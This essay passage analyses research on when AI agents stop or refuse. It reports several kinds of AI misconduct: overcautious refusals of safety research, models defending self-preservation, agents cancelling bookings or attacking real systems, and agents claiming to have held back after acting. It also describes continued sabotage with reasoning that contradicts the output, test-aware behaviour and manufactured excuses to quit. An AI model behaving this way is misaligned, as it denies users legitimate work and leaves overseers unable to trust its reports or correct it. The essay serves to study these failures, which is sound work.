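Models also refuse too much outside security, and some have declined to help with AI safety research. *Blind Refusal*, an April 2026 newsletter article from Philosophy of Computing, describes a study of 18 models and 1,290 requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Most of the models overwhelmingly refused. Grok helped much more often, but it was also unusually willing to help people evade the good rules that the researchers had included as a control group, so its willingness to help isn't clear evidence of better judgement.

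A control group shows whether a model treats two kinds of request differently on average. AgentAbstain, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, allows a closer comparison by pairing nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair, a single change to the request, the tools or the simulated environment makes it a mistake to proceed.

An agent that always refuses gets one half of each pair right, so a simple average would give it 50%, but its paired score is zero because only complete pairs count. Random guessing does little better. If an agent acts with probability *p* whatever the task, it passes the task it should carry out with probability *p* and the one it should stop with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of passing both is

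p × (1 − p)

This is at most 25%, when *p* is one half. To do better, the agent has to base its behaviour on the detail that changed. The tasks it should carry out also reveal whether it gives up on work it could have finished.

The benchmark covers eight reasons to stop. The last column shows the average paired score for each, calculated from the published results for 17 models.

| Reason to stop | Example | Average paired score |
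|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Send "the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| Contradictory request | Book a flight from Paris for the day the user arrives there | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Post the user's salary details to the whole company | 36% |
| Missing tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
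| Failed tool | A step that the task can't do without keeps returning an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user gives a meeting time of 2 pm, but the calendar has 3 pm | 28% |
| Danger found during the task | Files to be deleted carry a label forbidding deletion | 55% |

The agents did best when they lacked a tool, perhaps because they then had no obvious way to continue. They did worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted and they could continue by ignoring one. The A330's autopilot had a fixed rule for conflicting speeds, but these agents had to notice the conflict and decide that it mattered.

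### The cancelled flight

Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a travel agent program to cancel an outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The order of the steps decides what happens if no suitable seat is available.

| Order of steps | Suitable seat available | No suitable seat |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the old flight, then look for a seat | The user gets the new flight | The user has no flight |
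| Look for a seat, then cancel the old flight | The user gets the new flight | The user keeps the old flight, and the agent asks what to do |

When a seat is available, both orders produce the same result, so the careless agent would get full marks on a benchmark with only that version. The careless order does harm only in the second version, where the agent gives up the original booking before discovering that no seat is available. It may then report honestly that it couldn't complete the request, but the original booking is still lost.

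To catch such cases, the benchmark checks both the agent's actions and its final reply. A program searches the record of actions for any change the agent should not have made, such as a cancellation or a payment. Another language model, GPT-5.4, reads the reply to see whether the agent refused or asked a question. If a task involves taking an action, the agent passes the version in which it should stop only if it withheld the action and explained itself. If the user wants only information, the result depends on the reply alone.

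Liu and colleagues call it "post-hoc abstention" when an agent takes the forbidden step and then claims to have held back. It happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped. On tasks that involve taking an action, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The contradiction was in the request, so they could have found it without searching for seats.

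An operator who reads only the final message in such a case would think that the agent had stopped in time, so the record of its actions is better evidence. The travel agent program does its damage before stopping, whereas most of the damage in NEAR's case came after it aborted its engine burn, when a missing command sent it tumbling. In both cases, an investigator has to examine more than the decision to stop.

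A more common failure was carrying on without objecting, which happened in 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have stopped. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged only during the task, the agent had already received the warning sign from a tool. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected contents. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

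### Results for 17 models

The paired scores averaged 45.7%, ranging from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen of the 17 models scored below 50%. All the scores are well above the 25% that guessing could reach, so the agents do respond to the details that matter, but far from reliably.

The two leading models had different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0% respectively, and was the only model to do better at stopping than at acting. Gemini's profile would suit a job where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and Claude's would be better for handling payments.

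Within each model, passing the first half of a pair was almost unrelated to passing the second, making it very slightly less likely on average. Later Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

The agents were also no more careful when their actions had lasting effects. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that involved only providing information. An agent should be more cautious about making an irreversible payment than about writing a report that the user can check. If the benchmark's two kinds of task differ in stakes this way, the similar rates suggest that the agents are miscalibrated, even if no single run would show it.

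### Limits of the test

Each model attempted each task only once. Paired scores are uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. When the researchers ran two models three times, the overall scores moved by about three points or less, but results on individual tasks changed more often. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, and the same limit applies to Cloudflare's two attempts. All 17 models were available by May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

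GPT-5.4, one of the 17 models tested, wrote the tasks and judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also tested, checked the tasks. This could favour some models, although GPT-5.4's judgements agreed closely with those of human reviewers and of judge models from two other families. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs, and each rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed. Flawed tasks are therefore unlikely to explain why the best score is below 60%.

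There is no human score for comparison, and some of the right answers are debatable. Many people would want an assistant to ask what "clean up my Gmail" means, but someone who always archives old messages might find the question irritating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are a reasonable default and that an employer's policies or a user's preferences could change the right answer.

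The simulated world is also simpler than a real one. Only the agent can change it, so no other customer can take the last window seat between the search and the cancellation. The user also can't answer a question and let the agent continue, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent that stops to ask would make good use of the reply.

AgentAbstain controls what differs between two tasks better than the contest study does, but its tasks are artificial. The contest study used real requests from students, and some of the problems with its wording results arise because it had no matched versions of those requests. A stronger study of security refusals could pair real defensive requests with versions in which one detail makes helping a mistake, and run each version many times.

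### Two related studies

Luo, Wen and Wang studied a similar question at about the same time in *Agentic Abstention* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues, that paper adapts existing tests of online shopping, computer terminal work and question answering so that some tasks are impossible, for instance because the request rests on a false premise or the item the agent had to buy doesn't exist. AgentAbstain uses newly generated tasks and covers a wider range of problems that emerge during the work, including failed tools and conflicting evidence.

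Luo and colleagues also measured how quickly an agent stops, which AgentAbstain doesn't report. Speed matters when an agent wastes hours on an impossible job, but it can be a misleading measure of harm. An agent that cancels the flight in its first step and then stops has done much more harm than one that wastes the user's time on ten unnecessary searches before stopping. A full assessment would record both the delay and whether the agent did anything irreversible before it stopped.

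In *Designing for Doubt* (2026), Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a safeguard for that last problem. Liu and colleagues describe it as a checkpoint that blocks an agent's action if the request is unclear, the agent hasn't verified something it needs to know, or the agent lacks the authority to act. The agent then has to ask a question, make a limited check or hand the task to someone else. In the flight example, a checkpoint before the cancellation could require the agent to find a seat first. The checkpoint would have its own false and missed aborts, but it would come while the user still had a booking.

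## AI models that refused to help with safety research

Safety research on AI differs from a task like malware analysis because the research may change the model itself or its successors. Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks a model to write training examples that would make the next version less likely to resist a shutdown, and the model replies that it isn't comfortable with this. The refusal could reflect a concern that the developers would share, for instance that nobody seems to have approved the change. It could also come from an overbroad habit of refusing anything that sounds like manipulation. Or the model could be resisting research that would remove a trait that training accidentally led it to protect.

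A refusal could come from sound caution, miscalibration or misalignment, and all three could produce the same words. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found models refusing to help with safety research while it was investigating whether they would sabotage such research by deliberately doing it badly. AI companies already use models for research, according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, and a model might undermine that work if it had learned to preserve its own capabilities or those of its successors.

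### Simulated work inside an AI company

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which they call Opus 4.5 Preview. Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, writing the user's messages and making up the output of the tools. The researchers varied four things:

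- the purpose of the research, which was either general (better mathematics, fewer tool errors) or related to safety (less self-preservation, fewer false reports of wrongdoing, different views on particular issues)
- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors for real traffic
- whether the research would change the model doing the work or a different model
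- whether the model worked alone or with a user

The researchers designed the safety purposes to provoke unusual behaviour, based on what they had seen from Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 Preview. The refusal rates therefore apply to tasks likely to cause problems for those two models, not to safety research in general. This also makes the comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 somewhat unfair.

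Counting refusals was complicated because the model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often did so after a refusal. If a model refused twice and then helped on the third attempt, it refused on at least one branch of the conversation, on two-thirds of the branches, and not on the last branch. Souly and colleagues kept these three measures separate.

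To check for sabotage, the researchers used language models as graders, with notes for each scenario on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like. The graders flagged a small share of the runs. The researchers read a subset of these and found that all of them were false alarms. In most, the model had done something less than ideal but given a reasonable justification. The researchers couldn't completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

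The graders flagged suspected sabotage at a low rate, and the manual review confirmed none of it. The review could not reveal sabotage that the graders had missed. With no confirmed cases, the researchers also had little to tune the graders against, so nobody knows how much sabotage the graders would miss.

### Who refused, and what

Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused safety tasks, and did so much more often than they refused general ones. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and the researchers saw no similar refusals from GPT-5. They plot the refusal rates but don't give exact numbers.

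The test itself partly caused some refusals of general research. The model running the simulation was told to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task sound worse. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Removing the pressure to find misalignment reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals but slightly increased those of Opus 4.5 Preview, so this pressure can't be the whole explanation.

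The researchers also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text that described the study's scenarios, and said it did not want to assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. Another time, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would say during a test that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the file.

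The two anecdotes show that the behaviour also occurred outside simulations, though they can't establish a rate. The formatting request is also the clearest example of a habit applied too broadly, since formatting text about deception doesn't deceive anyone.

### Testing the stated reasons

The models gave three main reasons for refusing. Each implies something about which scenarios they should have refused most.

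| Stated reason | What to expect if it drove the refusals | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The research has the wrong aim | Refusals depend on the purpose | Models refused safety purposes much more often |
| A model should not help to train itself | Fewer refusals when the research concerns another model | No overall difference |
| The change is too broad to make without human approval | More refusals for writing training data than for summarising results | Rates varied between activities, with no clear pattern |

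The purpose of the research clearly mattered most in whether the models refused, but that alone doesn't settle how to judge the refusals, because refusals caused by a moral objection, a habit or resistance could all depend on the purpose.

The models' objections to the purpose of the research are more revealing. Some said that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. That view is defensible but mostly beside the point, because the task was to reduce false reports. Others said that a model's self-preservation is valid in some circumstances and important to keep. This objection, the closest thing in the study to evidence of misalignment, is harder to excuse because developers may need to remove a model's tendency to preserve itself.

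The models gave a sensible-sounding objection to self-training but didn't apply it consistently. They refused much less often when asked to train a model to be better at mathematics, even when that model was their own. They also refused work on another model about as often as work on themselves, but this is weaker evidence of inconsistency because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a model could still see the other one as its replacement.

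The concern about approval is the most reasonable of the three. A careful employee would also hesitate to change a company's production training data without permission, and the models sometimes offered recommendations instead. Declining to make the change directly could be sound caution when a scenario gave no sign of approval. Asking who had approved the work would have been better still.

The refusals were also often fragile. Opus 4.5 Preview refused less when it could reason before answering. In its chain of thought, it sometimes planned to refuse, then decided that it was overthinking the wider implications and should just do the task. Models working alone sometimes complied after two or three automatic messages that told them to continue but contained no new argument. A firm principle or a determined effort to block the research should have survived those messages, so the refusals were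 more likely a habit, like those that Cloudflare saw disappear after trivial changes.

Miscalibration is therefore the best overall verdict, though not a firm one, and it fits the defence of self-preservation least well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 calls the refusals "overrefusals", which means much the same thing, but Anthropic was judging its own model.

A sharper test would be to ask a model to reduce self-preservation in another model, and then to increase it by the same method. A model with a sound concern for safety should be more willing to help with the reduction. A model that habitually avoids the topic would refuse both requests, and one that protects the trait would refuse only the reduction.

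### Later models that rarely refused

Later in April 2026, UK AISI published results for four Claude models: Mythos Preview, a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 (Opus 4.7 Preview), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found refusal rates close to zero for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview. They found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models, but all four sometimes completed only part of a task.

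A UK AISI blog post of the same title describes the near absence of refusals as an improvement. That is correct if the earlier refusals were a habit that Anthropic has since trained away. But the fall in refusals is weak evidence that they were a habit, because training can also suppress refusals that came from a misaligned aim.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that the earlier refusals were miscalibrated and a 20% chance that they were misaligned. Suppose also that refusals would nearly vanish in later models with a probability of 90% in the first case and 70% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the fall raises the chance of miscalibration only to

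0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 84%

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable either. The later evaluation used an expanded set of 297 scenarios, in which the models always worked alone, and it didn't include Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Running those two models on the new scenarios would show how much of the fall came from differences between the models rather than changes to the test.

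Models with similarly low refusal rates can also differ in important ways. In another test, Kirk and colleagues placed each model partway through a task that an earlier model had begun to sabotage. A well-behaved model would point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview had both almost never refused, but Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were 4% and 3%.

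When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it, the model's private reasoning was inconsistent with its visible output 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. In the inconsistent cases, someone reading only the output could have taken the work for an honest attempt. The situation is artificial, since models may rarely inherit work like this, and it provides less direct evidence than the test for spontaneous sabotage.

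### Open refusals and quiet underperformance

An open refusal is inconvenient, but the researcher knows at once that the work isn't done. They can question the reason, change the request or give the task to someone else. If the model quietly underperforms instead, they may rely on a flawed result.

The partly completed tasks are difficult to judge. The models may have found the work too hard, misunderstood it or stopped too early, but they may also have held back on work that an earlier model would have openly refused. Kirk and colleagues did not count these runs as sabotage, and there is no need to assume a hidden motive. A disguised refusal becomes more plausible if models leave safety tasks unfinished much more often than general research tasks of similar difficulty. If the rates are equal, the likely explanation is lack of ability or persistence.

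Comparing a model's completion rates on safety tasks and general tasks takes far more evidence than spotting a refusal. Suppose a model completes 70% of general tasks but only 60% of equally difficult safety tasks. Researchers would need about 350 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to be confident that the two sets of tasks were equally difficult.

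Operators can easily overlook even an open refusal. In the study by Souly and colleagues, models working alone had a tool to signal that they had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview frequently used it without attempting the task. An operator who checked only for that signal would have counted the task as done.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards deliberately weakened the model's help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered, but users got no notice that its help was limited. Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, visibly redirected users to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers complained,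 it apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

The company had chosen these limits, so they are not evidence about the model's own aims. But a user who received a poor answer had no good way to tell whether the cause was a hard problem, a weak model or the safeguard. Safety researchers had particular reason to worry. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the border between frontier development and safety research is extremely blurry and that the program enforcing it would make mistakes. Researchers can at least report those mistakes when the limit is visible.

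A developer that wants fewer refusals should also check the quality of the work. Training that penalises only explicit refusals could leave the model reluctant and teach it to make a weak attempt instead. UK AISI's results don't show that this happened, but a near-zero refusal rate can't rule it out.

### When the model suspects a test

Both sets of results also depend on how the models behave when they suspect a test. Souly and colleagues searched the models' output and any readable reasoning for mentions that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned this in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its full chain of thought.

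The models sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test but often went on to treat the situation as real, and a model can also suspect a test without writing it down. The researchers therefore asked the Claude models directly to tell test transcripts from real ones. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But the models could reliably recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

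Making the simulated tools more realistic won't remove the model's suspicion, because the task itself arouses it. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter if companies actually assign such tasks, since the same suspicion would then arise in real work. That argument is reasonable for models already doing sensitive safety research, but less reassuring for tests of jobs that companies have not yet given to models.

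A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. The model may refuse work that it would do for a real colleague because it thinks somebody is trying to trick it, or help when it otherwise wouldn't because it thinks the examiner wants cooperation. The two refusals in the researchers' own work are useful here because nobody had staged them.

Anthropic found that the released version of Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less than the preview that UK AISI had tested, but mentioned tests somewhat more. Anthropic also compared the internal activity of an early version and the final one on several tests, including one for research sabotage. The final version showed more activity associated with storytelling and less associated with harmful requests. Anthropic considers the meaning unclear, but suggests that the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios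 as low-stakes stories. If so, it might have refused less because it took the requests less seriously, and the drop in refusals would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a real request.

The later evaluation has the same weakness. All four models it tested could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, and Opus 4.7 Preview said unusually often, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Its clean record on refusals and sabotage is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the same record in real research would be.

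Newer models have made this harder. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools to read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. The percentage would rise whether a model became more careful or more reckless when it suspected a test.

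A model's explanation of its own suspicion may not help much either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

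Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. The same should apply to refusals of legitimate research. A model that suspects a test and refuses has still failed to do useful work, and it may have the same suspicion when the work is real.

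## Coding agents that gave up early

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it stopped partway through tasks. It would do some of the work and then declare a good stopping point, ask whether to continue, or blame a failing test on somebody else's code. Many users called it lazy, which is a claim about the model's character. But Claude Code is also a harness, the software around the model that sets how much it reasons, how much of its earlier reasoning it can see, and what standing instructions it gets. Anthropic changed all three in March and April.

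### An audit of 6,852 sessions

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted an audit on the code-sharing site GitHub and concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude generated the attached report. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the full text and explains that Claude worked from Ben Vanik's logs. The 6,852 sessions in the report therefore come from one developer working on four software projects between 30 January and 1 April.

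The logs contain 234,760 tool calls, steps in which the model reads or edits a file or runs a command. Most of the audit's measures got steadily worse.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
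| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait"), per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The audit also counted attempts to stop. Vanik had written a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. The hook searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the agent to keep working. According to the audit, this happened 173 times between 8 and 25 March, including 43 times on the worst day. In 73 cases the agent had denied responsibility for a failure, in 40 it had asked permission to continue, and in 18 it had declared a stopping point. The total is approximate, because the audit's categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176.

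### What the counts can show

The audit lists zero catches before 8 March but omits the date Vanik installed the hook. He added each phrase after a specific incident, so a hook written in March would have caught nothing in February, however the agent had behaved.

The hook also can't distinguish a bad stop from a good one. It assumes that all tests passed before the agent started, so it treats every failure as the agent's fault. If a test was already broken, an agent that correctly reported this would still count as dodging. Forcing agents to continue also has risks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in situations where they could not proceed without outside help, and about a third of the runs that needed help used up their whole budget anyway.

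Laurenzo described the team's work as "very consistent", but the audit describes a large change in it. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, with some agents delegating research to others. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the count might record an edit without a read. According to the audit, requests to the model grew 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February figure can't be complete, though, because the same table lists 5,608 user prompts for that month, and answering a prompt normally takes at least one request.

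The baseline also rests on little data. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the third, and Vanik had lost most of his January logs. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the first few days of the record and 6.3 a week later, so the ratio could evidently change more than threefold during what Vanik considered the good period.

Even so, a sixfold rise in interruptions per tool call is good evidence that the agent was serving this user worse, but much weaker evidence of why. The audit attributed the decline to reduced reasoning and tied it to the date when Claude Code began hiding its reasoning text. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the hiding affected only the display, and that Claude may have misread the missing text as missing reasoning. The timing can't settle this, because the hiding began on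 5 March, a day after Anthropic made a change that did reduce reasoning.

### Three changes to the product

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Those left on the default |
| Bug that repeatedly cleared earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
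| Instruction to be brief | 16–20 April | Those on any of three Claude models |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. An agent has to work out whether a job is finished, what else an edit might break and why a test failed. With less reasoning, it is more likely to accept the first plausible answer, such as that the test was already failing before its edit.

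The bug came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of each conversation so that they don't have to process it again at every step. The copy expires after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to clear the older reasoning once at that point, before the servers reprocessed the rest. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model could still see which files it had changed, but not why. If it had planned to change a function and then update the four places that use it, it could lose the plan and mistake the finished function for the whole job. The bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, probably because each deletion made the stored copy unusable.

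The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had found that the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, but that the extra words helped it with hard problems. A short final message leaves little room to list what remains undone, so a user could mistake a partial job for a complete one.

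The bug was a malfunction and the other two changes were miscalibrations, so none of the three is evidence about the model's aims.

### Why the causes were hard to find

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. On 2 April, a user who had kept the default effort would have seen shallow reasoning all day. A user who had chosen high effort would have seen nothing wrong until they returned from a long break and the agent began to repeat itself. A third user, with high effort and no long breaks, would have noticed neither problem. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, but the second user's problem continued until 10 April. The brevity instruction followed on 16 April and could affect all three users.

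Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to tell the reports from the normal variation in user feedback. Its tests fell short in a different way for each change. They showed that medium effort made the model slightly less capable, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, much as NEAR's missing command was in a script that ran only after an abort. Staff were also often using different builds from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug's cause.

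The brevity instruction passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it was a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, a simple comparison would need about 2,900 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What the postmortem leaves unexplained

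In a blog post the day after the postmortem, the developer Simon Willison concluded that the harness was to blame, not the models (Willison, 2026). He is right about the three faults that Anthropic found, but the dates in the audit don't fit those faults well.

The brevity instruction was added two weeks after the audit's logs end, and the bug shipped the day after the hook's last recorded catch. Of the three changes, only the lower default effort came early enough to have contributed to the 173 catches. But the audit's author wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the problems had continued for a month with effort set to maximum. If effort was at maximum throughout, the lower default doesn't explain the catches either.

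Much of the decline also came too early for the lower default on 4 March to explain it. By the week of 23 February, the number of files the agent read per edit had fallen from 6.6 to 3.2, nearly three-quarters of the eventual drop to 2.0. The audit estimated the length of the model's reasoning from the size of a signature attached to each block, which closely tracks the length of the text. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month. It was 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after the reasoning was fully hidden, so the lower default had almost no effect on it.

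Anthropic had also released a new model, Opus 4.6, in early February, and on 9 February Claude Code adopted "adaptive thinking", in which the model chooses how long to reason on each turn. Cherny acknowledged that this would have affected the depth of reasoning, but the postmortem doesn't mention it.

Some direct evidence counts against adaptive thinking. Another user sent Cherny five sessions, all run at high effort. Cherny found that the turns in which the model had made things up contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. The user tried it and still got poor results, though a second user reported a huge improvement. The sessions show that low default effort wasn't the only cause of bad work, but five sessions from one dissatisfied user aren't enough to tell how common the problem was.

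A few people in the same discussion had noticed similar behaviour when they used Opus 4.6 through other companies' harnesses. That would point to the model or to Anthropic's servers, but these were impressions, and some of the commenters had just read about the decline. A much better test would be to run the same tasks on the same model through both Claude Code and another harness, with equal effort settings.

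Other users suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports this suspicion and the company's denial that it degrades its models to serve demand. The audit tested for rationing by time of day and found 18% less reasoning outside working hours, the opposite of what users expected. The audit's explanation was that the low points, at 5 pm and 7 pm Pacific time, matched peak internet use, but this is weak support for rationing because the explanation was chosen after seeing the data.

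InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports two further complaints. Users said Claude Code was handing work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they realised, and one said the brevity instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. InfoQ nevertheless thinks the audit's symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, which they do, although most of the dates don't match. The three causes may be real faults but not the only ones, as with the Gemini 6 shutdown, where there was a dust cover in the engine as well as a loose plug.

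### Excuses learned in training

A rival explanation is that models learn to quit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Suppose a hard task can be solved, and the model would succeed with probability *p* if it kept working. Suppose also that a grader would accept the claim that the task is impossible with probability *q*, and reward it equally. Quitting then pays better whenever

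q > p

If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task and the grader accepts 20% of excuses for stopping, training would favour the excuses. The model would learn to write convincing reasons to stop, even if it had no dislike of work.

In September 2026, as part of a review of incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, Anthropic searched the training records of Claude Mythos 5 for biased reasoning. A classifier flagged episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint. Of these episodes, 18.6% fell into the category "manufactured excuse to give up". In the published example, the model calls a task infeasible, reconsiders, and then declares it impossible anyway.

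The 18.6% is a share of flagged episodes, and only a few in every hundred episodes were flagged. Multiplying it by the flag rate at each stage of training gives a rough share of all episodes.

| Stage of training | Flagged, per 10,000 episodes | Excuses to give up, per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 340 | About 63 |
| Middle | 170 | About 32 |
| Late | 200 | About 37 |

So the model made up an excuse to give up in roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of all episodes, assuming the category's share stayed the same throughout. This range leaves out any episodes in which the model quit early without arguing for it, since those would not have been flagged. Another 10.5% of flagged episodes involved explaining away failures, such as dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch. This behavior closely resembles the largest group of stops that Vanik's hook caught.

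Flagged episodes did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that its training consistently rewards biased reasoning. This is reassuring about flagged episodes overall, but excuses to quit could have become more common while other kinds declined. The breakdown covers Mythos 5, while the spring complaints were mostly about Opus 4.6, so it shows that a Claude model can produce such excuses but not whether they caused those complaints.

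An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, had already tended to stop early. InfoQ (2026) describes models behaving more cautiously as they near the limit on how much text they can handle, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic found this so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough, and its engineers had to pass the work to a new agent with an empty history. Vanik's hook also caught a few stops of this type, in which the agent proposed to continue in a new session.

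Training alone can't explain why a model gets worse from one week to the next, because a released model doesn't keep learning from its users. But training could still have left Opus 4.6 with a tendency to make excuses, and a change to the harness could then have made the excuses more frequent by reducing the reasoning the model used to notice and correct them.

This tendency is hard to remove because some tasks really are impossible. Anthropic built training tasks with a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A model that can't tell an impossible task from a hard one might learn to give up on both, and early evidence weakly suggested that these tasks made the model lazier. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without, and released the second, which its employees found much more usable. The second version had also learned to ask fewer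 unnecessary questions, so it was unclear which difference the employees liked. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It no longer thinks they made the model much lazier, and it believes their absence contributed to Mythos 5's unusually reckless behaviour.

### Later complaints about other models

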